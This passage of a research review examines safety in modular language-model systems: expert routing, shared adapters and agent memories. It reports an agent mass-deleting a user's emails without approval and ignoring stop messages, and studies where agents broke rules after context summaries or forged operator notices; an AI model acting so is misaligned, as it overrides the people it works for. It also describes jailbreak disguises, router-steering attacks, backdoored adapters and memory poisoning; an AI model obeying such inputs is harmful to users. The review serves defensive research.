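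Neither test shows that these were the only experts worth training. When the researchers trained randomly chosen experts in the same way, the models resisted the disguise used in training just as well. They also refused many more harmless requests, with over-refusal 22 to 72 points higher than under RASA. The researchers take this as further evidence of shortcuts, but it might mean that almost any large group of experts can be trained to refuse. A restoration test on those models would help distinguish the two explanations.

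RASA's clearest advantage is in over-refusal, which the paper measured with the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Original | RASA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 17% | 12–24% | 72–100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5% | 9–24% | 50–97% |

RASA still made Qwen refuse more harmless prompts than before, nearly five times as many when the training used all three disguises. But full fine-tuning made both models close to useless in some settings. After full fine-tuning on DeepInception requests, OLMoE refused every harmless prompt and scored about 1% on school maths, compared with 64% under RASA.

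These appear to be the same fully fine-tuned models used in the restoration test, since their scores match. A developer would normally mix ordinary tasks into safety training to prevent such a collapse, and the resulting model might depend less on rerouting. The test is good evidence that the shortcut can occur, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs in a carefully trained commercial model.

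### How far the repair reaches

Repairing experts against one disguise did little against the others, particularly in Qwen. The table gives the share of harmless answers.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B, disguise used in training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
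| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only training on FlipAttack carried over much, and mainly to DeepInception. The experts that RASA selects may partly explain this. In OLMoE, the groups it selected for two different disguises shared 31% to 38% of their combined members, while about 7% would be expected for random groups. The disguises therefore share some experts, but each also involves many of its own.

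Training on all three disguises worked much better, including on harmful requests from a separate collection. OLMoE answered between 87% and 99% of those requests harmlessly, depending on the disguise. But these requests used the same three disguises as the training, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

The researchers also built an attack that tries to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded on 85% of requests to the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. These results support the idea that safety based on rerouting is easier to get around, but they come from one attack on one small model.

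In longer conversations where the attacker adapted its messages, OLMoE gave harmless answers in only 20% of cases after standard RASA training. A version of RASA that accounts for the whole conversation raised this to between 45% and 55%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. The paper leaves open whether those attacks reach unrepaired experts or whether the repair stops working as the conversation gets longer.

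Most of these figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated OLMoE's answers 4 to 5 points lower but agreed on more than 90% of individual cases, so the choice of judge probably matters less than the choice of attacks. The models are also fairly small, with at most 47 billion parameters.

### When later training moves the route

Routes can also change when nobody is trying to make a model safer. A company might take an aligned model and fine-tune it to summarise conversations, and the new training may alter which experts process harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this safety routing drift. For a harmful request x, they measure it as

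d(x) = KL(p_aligned(x) ‖ p_tuned(x))

which compares the router's shares before and after fine-tuning, at the last token of the request.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions. In a second experiment, they used 5,000 summarising examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Drift and the share of harmful answers grew during training in both experiments, although the harmful examples had a much larger effect. The two were strongly correlated, but both would rise as training went on even if neither caused the other.

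Their remedy, *SafeMoE*, shows the model 100 harmful requests at regular intervals during fine-tuning and penalises it for routing them differently from the aligned model. In the summarising experiment, OLMoE's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 62% without the method and to 5% with it. In five larger models fine-tuned only on harmful examples, the method reduced the rate from between 67% and 84% to between 2% and 8%. It added about 2% to training time, and the models lost little of what they had learned about the new task.

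The results don't prove that stable routes kept the models safe. In most of these experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only small adapters in the attention layers. The routers' weights stayed the same, so the routes changed because the routers' inputs changed. To preserve the routes, *SafeMoE* had to keep those inputs close to the originals, and the experts receive the same inputs. The models may have continued to refuse because their internal representation of a harmful request had changed less, with stable routes as a side effect. Forcing the original routes on a model fine-tuned without the penalty would test this more directly.

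*SafeMoE* did poorly as a comparison method in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. It raised the share of harmless answers to disguised requests by only 4 to 8 points, to between 8% and 13% on Qwen. But SafeMoE is meant to preserve an aligned model's behaviour, and the original Qwen already complied with nearly all of these requests, so keeping its routes would keep that weakness. Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE on plain harmful requests, which their models almost always refused before fine-tuning. The poor result is therefore little evidence against using the method as intended.

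If safety training has rerouted harmful requests away from a faulty expert, a customer who later fine-tunes the model might unintentionally send some of them back to it. A penalty like the one in *SafeMoE* could prevent this by preserving the new routing, but the expert would still be faulty. Neither study tested the two kinds of training in sequence.

### Training the experts that every token uses

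Another approach is to put refusals in the shared experts, which no router can bypass. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained small adapters, attached only to these experts, on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request. The adapters contained at most 0.25% as many weights as the model.

Across four models, the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests fell from 6–61% to 1–16%. Average scores on five tests of general ability dropped by less than one point. Disguised requests were harder to stop, with harmful answers falling from 70% to 47% on DeepSeekMoE-16B but only from 66% to 58% on Qwen1.5-MoE.

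Meng and colleagues also compared shared experts with routed ones on Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of their method meant to preserve a model's existing safety behaviour. Training the shared experts cut harmful answers to plain requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training three routed experts, with about the same number of new weights, cut them only to 22.2% and had almost no effect on harmful answers to disguised requests.

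This seems to conflict with RASA's near-perfect scores, but the experiments differ. Meng and colleagues chose routed experts by how strongly they respond to harmful content, not by comparing plain and disguised versions of a request. They also didn't train on the disguises they used for testing. Their result gives reason to doubt that repairing routed experts always works well, but it isn't a failed replication of RASA.

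Refusals in shared experts apply on every route, so they can't vary with the user. Some models, including Mixtral, have no shared experts.

Training shared experts can also weaken the protection that routed experts provide. In Qwen3.5, which has a very small shared expert, Meng and colleagues disabled the parts of the routed experts that respond most to harmful requests. The model then gave harmful answers to 13.2% of plain requests with shared-expert training and 5.9% without it. The researchers suggest the training may have altered the model's routing, even though it never changed the router's weights.

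## Can someone make the system use a harmful module or a harmful combination?

A person who wants a harmful answer may be able to exploit the way a system selects and combines its modules. Their options depend on what they control. An ordinary user controls only the wording of a request. Someone who publishes an adapter or writes entries into a shared memory bank controls what a module contains. Someone who can add modules to a system also influences which ones act together.

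### Wording that changes the route

Most published attacks on modular systems alter a module and leave the router alone. The closest evidence on how a request's wording affects routing comes from systems that route requests between whole models. Even for those systems, *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found only two earlier papers on attacks that change the route.

One study tested four routers that choose between GPT-4o and a cheaper model, Mixtral-8x7B, by estimating whether a request needs the stronger one. It used 250 harmful prompts, most of them already disguised with known jailbreaks. Without a router, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%, so an attacker was much more likely to get a harmful answer if the request went to Mixtral.

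Each router normally sent about half of the prompts to each model. The researchers then added text intended to make the router choose Mixtral. The table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

| How the router judges a request | Normal wording | Attacker can read the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
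| Learned scores for requests and models | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The worst result follows almost exactly from the two models' own rates. In that test, 96.2% of the prompts went to Mixtral, which would give

0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% ≈ 73.5%

against a measured 73.4%. The added text apparently changed which model answered and did little else. The weaker model's failure rate therefore limits what this kind of attack can achieve, so making the weakest option safer helps even if the router remains easy to fool. The last column may overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers used the four tested routers when they prepared that attack.

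These results may not carry over to value modules. Extra words can easily make a request look harder or simpler than it is, but a safety gate judges whether the request is harmful, and someone who wants a harmful answer has to leave enough of the request intact for the model to understand it. However, adapter routers often compare a request with past examples, and the similarity-based router in this test was the second most vulnerable when the attacker could read its scores.

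Publishers may also be able to influence which adapters a router chooses. Shekar and Krishnan's router reads a short description of each adapter. The router built by D Souza and colleagues summarises each adapter from examples, and new adapters can join its pool during use without training. If publishers supply the descriptions or examples, they control part of the information the router uses. How much misrouting this could cause is an open question.

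Zhang and colleagues trained a filter that screens prompts before they reach the router. It detected more than 99% of manipulated prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary ones on average. Those figures cover existing attacks, and someone who knew about the filter could try to write prompts that evade it. A router that relies on account settings, as MOSAIC's can, avoids the problem unless the user deceives the operator.

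### Shared adapters with hidden triggers

An attacker who publishes an adapter doesn't need to fool the router, because people will load the adapter for its advertised task. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that merges a backdoored adapter with an ordinary one. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the refusal rate on 99 harmful prompts fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. Accuracy on a reading test fell by about one point, from 73.4%, so an operator who checked only the advertised skill would have seen little change.

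The same attack scored 95–96% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but that figure is misleading because the survey counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. The model refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge and 4–5% afterwards, so it would score high even if the adapter did nothing.

Defenders usually don't know what triggers a backdoor, so their chance of finding it depends on how many other inputs also activate it. Lelle (2026) studied this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using adapters that teach a model to recognise prompt injections (texts that try to take over an AI system). The backdoored adapters labelled an injection as harmless if it came with a certain phrase. On ordinary inputs, they were about as accurate as clean adapters, at around 95%.

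Lelle tested a classifier, not a model that refuses requests. But a system of value modules could use such a classifier as its router, and a backdoor in the router could keep the safety module switched off.

The trigger phrase cited a document from one series of technical standards. In the most heavily poisoned adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, new citations from the same series worked as triggers 96% of the time. Citations of other standards in the same format worked 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The model had apparently learned the name of the series rather than the general form of a citation.

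Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same phrase, responded mainly to its ordinary first word instead. In the two adapters that learned the backdoor, phrases beginning with that word triggered it 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. When Lelle gave the Qwen model a longer trigger made of common words, only close variants of it worked. So a defender who guesses the right kind of phrase still can't be sure which part of it the model responds to.

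### How well can defenders detect a backdoor?

Lelle's behavioural check adds each of about 20 phrases to known injections and tests whether any phrase makes the adapter change its answers. His weight check measures how much the size of the adapter's changes varies between parts of the network, and it doesn't require running the model.

| Base model | Backdoored adapters the behavioural check caught | AUC of the weight check |
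|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 of 30 with related phrases on the list, 25 or 26 without | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 6 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |

The behavioural check worked when its list lacked the exact trigger but included other citations from the same series. When the list included no citations from that series, the check missed only adapters whose backdoors worked some of the time. The longer trigger was harder to find, and one of the check's two measures failed on it completely when the list contained nothing similar.

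The check raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters for the small Qwen model, but this was guaranteed because Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among them. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above that threshold. The same threshold also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama, with one clean adapter each. That is encouraging, but a public hub with thousands of harmless adapters needs a much better estimate of the false alarm rate.

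The weight check failed on the larger Qwen model because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Lelle tried 19 statistics on that model, and the best caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. On Llama, some other statistics perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, but there were only three of each. A meaningless statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters highest by chance one time in 20, so a perfect result is weak evidence when there are many statistics to choose from.

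Detectors can also fail when the attack changes. Li and colleagues describe a weight-based detector that was almost perfect on a collection of 13,300 adapters but caught none of the adapters from a later attack. They also tested a behavioural detector built for backdoors that remove refusals. Its original paper reported an average AUC of 0.996, but on backdoors that change a classifier's labels, the detector caught at most 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate.

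Instead of deciding whether an adapter has a backdoor, a defender can try to weaken any backdoor it might have. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, compute the refusal direction for the base model and again with the adapter loaded, then compare the two at each layer:

s = cosine similarity of r_base and r_adapted

On Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was clearly lower for five backdoored adapters than for a clean one. The repair steers the model's activations mainly along the base model's refusal direction. It changes no weights and can be applied without knowing the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate for harmful requests that contain the trigger, averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

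| Model | No defence | More training on clean data | Pruning | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 50.1% |

Of these methods, only LoRA-Patch helped much, and 39% to 50% of the attacks still succeeded. Maths accuracy fell by about two points or less on the Llama models and slightly more on Mistral. But maths problems don't test whether the patch makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

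The method is also poorly suited to value modules. Huo and colleagues trained their adapters on maths, where a shift in the refusal direction is suspicious. In a value module, that shift could be intended. A *Palette* adapter, for instance, is supposed to relax refusals, and the patch might undo this.

### Modules that are safe alone and unsafe together

Even modules without backdoors can fail in combination. With two adapters active, a layer uses

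W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The weights add up neatly, but the behaviour may not, because refusing is closer to a threshold than to a sum. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above zero. The base model gives a harmful request a score of 1.0, and each of two adapters lowers it by 0.6:

one adapter: 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model refuses

both adapters: 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model answers

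*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) reports that adapters that each passed a refusal test on their own stopped refusing when merged. Combinations can also fail without an attacker, as MOSAIC's separately trained rules did.

Some modular designs may make harmful combinations less likely. *Palette* trains each adapter to reproduce the base model's activations outside its own domain, so that its effect there is close to zero and adapters can be added together. It reports that this also held for domains left out of training. *LoRA on the Go* (2025), which selects and merges 20 adapters for each input, argues that its adapters interfere little because irrelevant ones get almost no weight.

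Both arguments are plausible for a few adapters, but effects that are each close to zero can add up when there are many. If 50 adapters each have a leftover effect of size ε on refusals in some unrelated domain, the total is about 7ε when the effects point in random directions and 50ε when they all point the same way. Someone could try to build a set of adapters whose effects all point the same way.

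Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A pool of 50 modules contains

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples

and about 47 trillion sets of 20. Adding one more module creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples, so a pool that grows during use can quickly outrun its tests.

Testing random combinations helps only if unsafe ones are common. If 12 of the 1,225 pairs are unsafe, a test of 100 random pairs has about a 36% chance of missing all of them, while an attacker who already knows which pair to load doesn't have to search.

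Separate models can also be dangerous in combination, even without being merged. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) split harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. An aligned model might do the difficult but harmless parts, while a weaker, less aligned model does the rest. Together the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

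The study used whole models, but a user might do something similar with modules by sending separate requests to different ones. The stronger model in these experiments could contribute without writing anything harmful, so a test that looks only for harmful outputs from each module would miss a module that contributed in the same way.

### Checking and limiting what a system loads

Provenance checks establish where a module came from and what its developer built it for. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) applied two such checks to 80 public adapters found by searching for two popular base models. Only six adapters both named exactly the right base model in their own files and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount.

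The other 74 were not necessarily broken. Eighteen failed to load, but 41 of the 62 that loaded listed a different base model, often another version of the same one, and may work well with that model. Still, an operator who picked adapters from the search results would often have got the wrong one.

Aharon and colleagues added an adapter built for Llama 3 to a Llama 3.1 model that already had four working adapters. The adapter's public page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file named Llama 3. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A behavioural test with ten short prompts did not detect the fault, because the adapter's effect on those prompts looked like that of a normal adapter.

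Another adapter, advertised for writing code, changed almost nothing. The same failure would be more serious in a safety adapter, because the operator who loaded it would believe that a rule was in force when it wasn't.

These were accidents, and the researchers say their checks don't detect backdoors. A malicious adapter can name the right base model and change the weights by a normal amount. Provenance checks are still useful against tampering if the operator records a fingerprint of each file it tests and confirms that the file it loads matches. It also helps to keep the original adapters and a list of what went into each merge, because merging can make it harder to trace a behaviour back to the adapter or provider responsible (*Compress then Merge*, 2026).

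The operator also has to test the modules together, at the strengths it will use. When Aharon and colleagues merged their four sound adapters at full strength, maths accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the score on a coding test fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. With every adapter at half strength, maths recovered to 70.5% and coding to 56.1%. Two of the adapters each lowered maths accuracy by about five points on their own, so testing the adapters separately would have predicted most of the maths loss, but not how much of it halving the strength would recover. Running value modules at half strength would also weaken any caution they add.

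A system that chooses a new combination of modules for every input has no fixed set of combinations to test. Its operator could record which combinations occur and test the common ones, but an attacker would look for rare ones.

Limiting which modules may act together makes testing manageable. If the operator sorts 50 modules into ten groups of five and allows combinations only within a group, there are 100 pairs and 100 triples to test. Allowing only one module at a time leaves 50 tests, though a user could still spread a task over several requests.

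Allowing only modules in the same group to be combined makes the system less flexible. A hospital might need the medical module together with one for local drug law. If these belong to different groups, a nurse who asks about an overdose gets an answer that draws on only one of them. The operator would have to put both in the same group and test the new combinations before allowing them.

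## What goes wrong when values must be looked up in a memory?

A memory bank can hold rules that no developer trained into the model. For example, a user may tell an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) to ask before deleting anything. The rule then works only if four steps succeed. The system has to store it, find it when it matters and keep it in the model's context until the agent acts, and the model has to obey it. The chance that the rule works is

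P = s × r × k × o

where s is the chance that the system stores the rule, r the chance that a search finds it, k the chance that it stays in context, and o the chance that the model obeys it, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. With an invented 95% at each step, P is about 81%, so the rule would fail in nearly one in five cases where it mattered. The agent might still ask out of general caution, but not because of the rule.

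A similarity search can also pick the wrong adapter, but once loaded, an adapter normally stays active for the whole request. A rule retrieved from a memory is only one part of the text in the context, and the system can lose it halfway through a task.

### Storing and finding the rule

Many memory systems have a model extract what seems worth remembering from a conversation instead of storing it word for word. An extractor that looks for facts may save that the user owns two laptops but skip the rule about deleting.

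*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked harmful instructions through five memory systems. The researchers planted these instructions in material the agent read, but a system has to store and find a legitimate rule in much the same way. In the simplest experiment, four systems stored the instruction in 98% to 99% of runs, while Mem0, which extracts facts, stored it in 61%.

The usual search converts the request and every stored entry into lists of numbers, q and m, and ranks the entries by

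cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. Only the top few entries reach the model. Suppose the user writes that their laptop is nearly full and asks the agent to make some room. Entries about the laptop and last month's clean-up may rank above the rule, which mentions neither laptops nor space. The rule concerns what the agent might do, whereas the search starts from what the user asked. If the system searches only once, before the task begins, a decision to delete something halfway through won't prompt another search.

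A memory system can store an instruction perfectly and still fail to retrieve it. Graphiti, another of the five systems, stores full records of past sessions, but its search returns short statements about how things are related. In one banking task, the planted instruction was stored word for word, but the search results did not include it.

Other entries can also crowd out a rule. Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before planting the instruction. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent followed the instruction in at least one later task.

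| Memory system | Instruction stored | Found in a later task | Followed when found | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 12% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 29% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 12% | 45% |

The added history barely affected storage, but searches found the instruction much less often. The rate fell from 56% to 8% for Letta and by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora. Old conversations could crowd out a legitimate rule in the same way. The column on following the instruction doesn't reliably measure how often models obey their users, because a model may resist a harmful instruction, and many of the later tasks gave it no natural occasion to comply.

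### When the entry itself goes wrong

Memory systems also merge and rewrite old entries. A user may allow the agent to delete duplicate photos only after the user has checked them, but the rewritten entry may record only that the user wants duplicates deleted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as authority collapse, in which an entry keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. It reports authority collapse in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored entry with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

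An entry can also become outdated. Suppose the user lets the agent delete spam freely, then withdraws that permission after losing an invoice. A store that only adds entries now contains both instructions, and the older one may match the next request better. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, such stores did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Those tests concerned facts, but a withdrawn permission poses the same problem.

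### An inbox that lost its rule

In February 2026, an agent appears to have lost almost exactly the rule in this example. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier text with a summary. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue says the original instruction was lost in the process. The agent began a mass deletion and continued despite several messages telling it to stop.

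Yue had to shut the agent down on the computer running it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). That record describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas Fortune (2026) quotes Yue on watching the agent "speedrun deleting" the inbox, so it is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. The explanation also relies on Yue's account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have contributed.

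In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 test sessions with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent to wait for approval. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the system summarised it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion.

The agent never deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule requiring approval in 75 sessions, and 28 of the 30 violations occurred in those. The violation rate was therefore about 37% without the rule and 8% with it. When the user repeated the rule straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. So the lost rule accounts for most of the violations, but the model sometimes broke the rule even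 when it was in its context.

### Which rules survive a summary?

Developers design summaries to keep a task going, which requires the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, but not standing rules. Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal that a rule has been lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with very large context limits did about equally well on long tasks whether the system compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent can recover details of its task by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation once a summary omits it.

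Across three kinds of long session, the methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of users' rules. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model they tested, kept anywhere from 7% to 98%, depending on the kind of session. Rules were more likely to be kept if users emphasised them, repeated them or stated them late in the conversation, but none of these made retention reliable. Shorter conversations helped more. In one kind of session, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew.

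Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after it disappears from their context. None of the seven models ever broke the rule while it was in context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the context was summarized once. Chen also checked five of the models, including in runs with deliberate interference, and found that agents broke 38% of the rules that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept. The summaries were very short, which probably caused more rules to be dropped.

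Violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose from 0% to 50%. Violations of norms that models already learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. The model can follow those norms without the memory because they are also in its weights. People put values in a memory mainly because training doesn't cover them, so the model usually can't rely on its weights for these values.

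The rule's location also matters. In a smaller test on three models, summarising raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the summary left intact.

Most of the difference between models came from which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 8 of 15 when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser could therefore make an agent break its rules more often without changing the agent itself.

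*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that rules are lost through rewriting rather than shortening. Part of its evidence is that replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising, but that test measured success on software tasks, not whether rules survived. In Chen's tests, cutting the oldest messages without rewriting anything led to more violations than summarising did (38% against 26%). Whether rules survive probably depends mainly on whether the system removes the user's own messages along with everything else.

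### Keeping rules out of the summary

Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message, copy any rule into a separate list, and add the list after each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Each test question had two possible answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

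Chen's version, constraint pinning, puts the exact rule back after each summary, adding about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. It also worked when 15 irrelevant rules accompanied the relevant one. But a company with 500 rules of that length would add about 23,500 tokens each time. If that is too many, a search has to choose which rules to include, which brings back the problems of finding the right one.

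Pinning worked less well against deception. When a message in the conversation falsely claimed that the operator had changed the rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Labeling the rule as one the conversation could not override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for real changes, because a model cannot reliably tell a genuine notice from a forged one when both arrive as text.

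### Planted memories

Agents write memories from emails, web pages and documents, so an outsider can plant a false entry without having access to the memory bank. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which an agent writes to its memory:

- It obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- It follows a standing order to save whatever seems relevant.
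- It summarises a conversation into long-term memory.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

They also describe nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from other text or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague criteria for what to save and don't require untrusted sources to be filtered out of summaries. The other five are in the surrounding software, which may, for example, save entries without checking them or let an agent refine a bad procedure with each use.

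Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running gpt-oss-120b. Hermes saved the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 65% of the time on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging across types gives an overall success rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

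Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. The mechanism is plausible, but because the two agents differ in several ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

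Hermes's design suits a rule about deletion because the rule loads without a search, but a false rule loads the same way. One possible fix is to load automatically only the rules that a user or operator entered directly, and to load everything else only if it ranks high enough in a search.

### Do legitimate memories protect an agent?

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that legitimate entries in an agent's memory can make a poisoning attack less likely to succeed. They studied an agent that answers questions about health records, using an attack meant to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate entries in memory, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%, respectively.

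On GPT-4o-mini, this was the same crowding effect, but here it helped the user. The legitimate entries took up places in the search results that the false ones would otherwise have filled. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

The study used a single pair of patients, and two of the six legitimate entries concerned the patient under attack. Yang and colleagues also found that a fuller memory weakened attacks, but less completely. In their test with 50 earlier sessions, agents using Memora followed the planted instruction in 5% of later tasks. But each run contained many tasks, and the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

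In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found that legitimate memories gave even less protection. They gave five types of office assistant a week's worth of legitimate emails and meetings, then sent messages with false content, worded like requests the user was likely to make. The assistants stored the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60%. Legitimate memories therefore help mainly when they match the user's request better than the planted entry does.

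Most entries in these studies are facts, past actions or instructions for particular tasks, not norms. Storage, search and crowding work much the same for any kind of entry, so those results probably carry over to norms. The rates at which agents act on an entry carry over less well. A planted entry can also defeat a norm without looking like one. For example, an agent that is supposed to ask before deleting anything may conclude that it has already asked if it retrieves a false record that the user has approved all deletions.

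### The cost of screening and repair

Filters built to catch malicious instructions miss many planted memories. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters, and the best caught 68% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. It caught only 42.5% of the attacks that resembled ordinary facts or past experiences.

Torres and colleagues built a screen that also considers the source. In one version, another model grades each candidate entry, and the screen computes a risk score

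V = t × (1 − o)

where t is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, and o ranges from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. An entry has to score below 0.6 and also seem useful enough. They report that their screens greatly reduce successful attacks at little cost in usefulness.

The formula is stricter about norms than about facts. "Ask before deleting anything" has a risk of 0 if the system has a record that it came from the user, but a risk of 1 if that record is lost, and the screen then rejects it. A false record of the user's approval has a risk of 0 from any source if the grader classes it as a fact. A memory of norms therefore needs reliable records of where each entry came from, more than a memory of facts does.

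The grading model can also be wrong. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every one of them a perfect score.

An operator can instead look for the responsible entries after something has gone wrong. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays a harmful event with one retrieved entry removed at a time and measures how much the harm decreases. It combines this with a check for entries that contradict similar ones, then deletes the most suspicious entries. In a question-answering test on GPT-4o where a fifth of the memory was malicious, the audit reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 0%. When a quarter was malicious, the rate was still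 60% after the audit because the remaining false entries supported each other.

The main drawback is the number of replays, since an event with five retrieved entries needs five. The method also can't start until someone notices the harm, and its results depend heavily on how it weighs the two signals. On the same test, attack success fell to 0% at the chosen weight of 0.6, but only to 34% at 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. An operator facing an unknown attack would have trouble finding the right weight.

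Removing entries can't reveal that a norm is missing, but adding the norm back in a replay could test for this. Chen did something similar with GLM-5.1. When a summary omitted the rule, the model violated it in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero.

In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of suspicious entries instead of deleting them. Their method, DREAM, adds small random changes to each entry's numerical representation and checks how stable it is. It then multiplies the entry's search score by a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for unstable entries. On one set of health records, attack success with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 91% to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70% to 77%. Ten queries took 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens, compared with 214 to 433 seconds and 57,000 to 75,000 tokens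 for four other defences.

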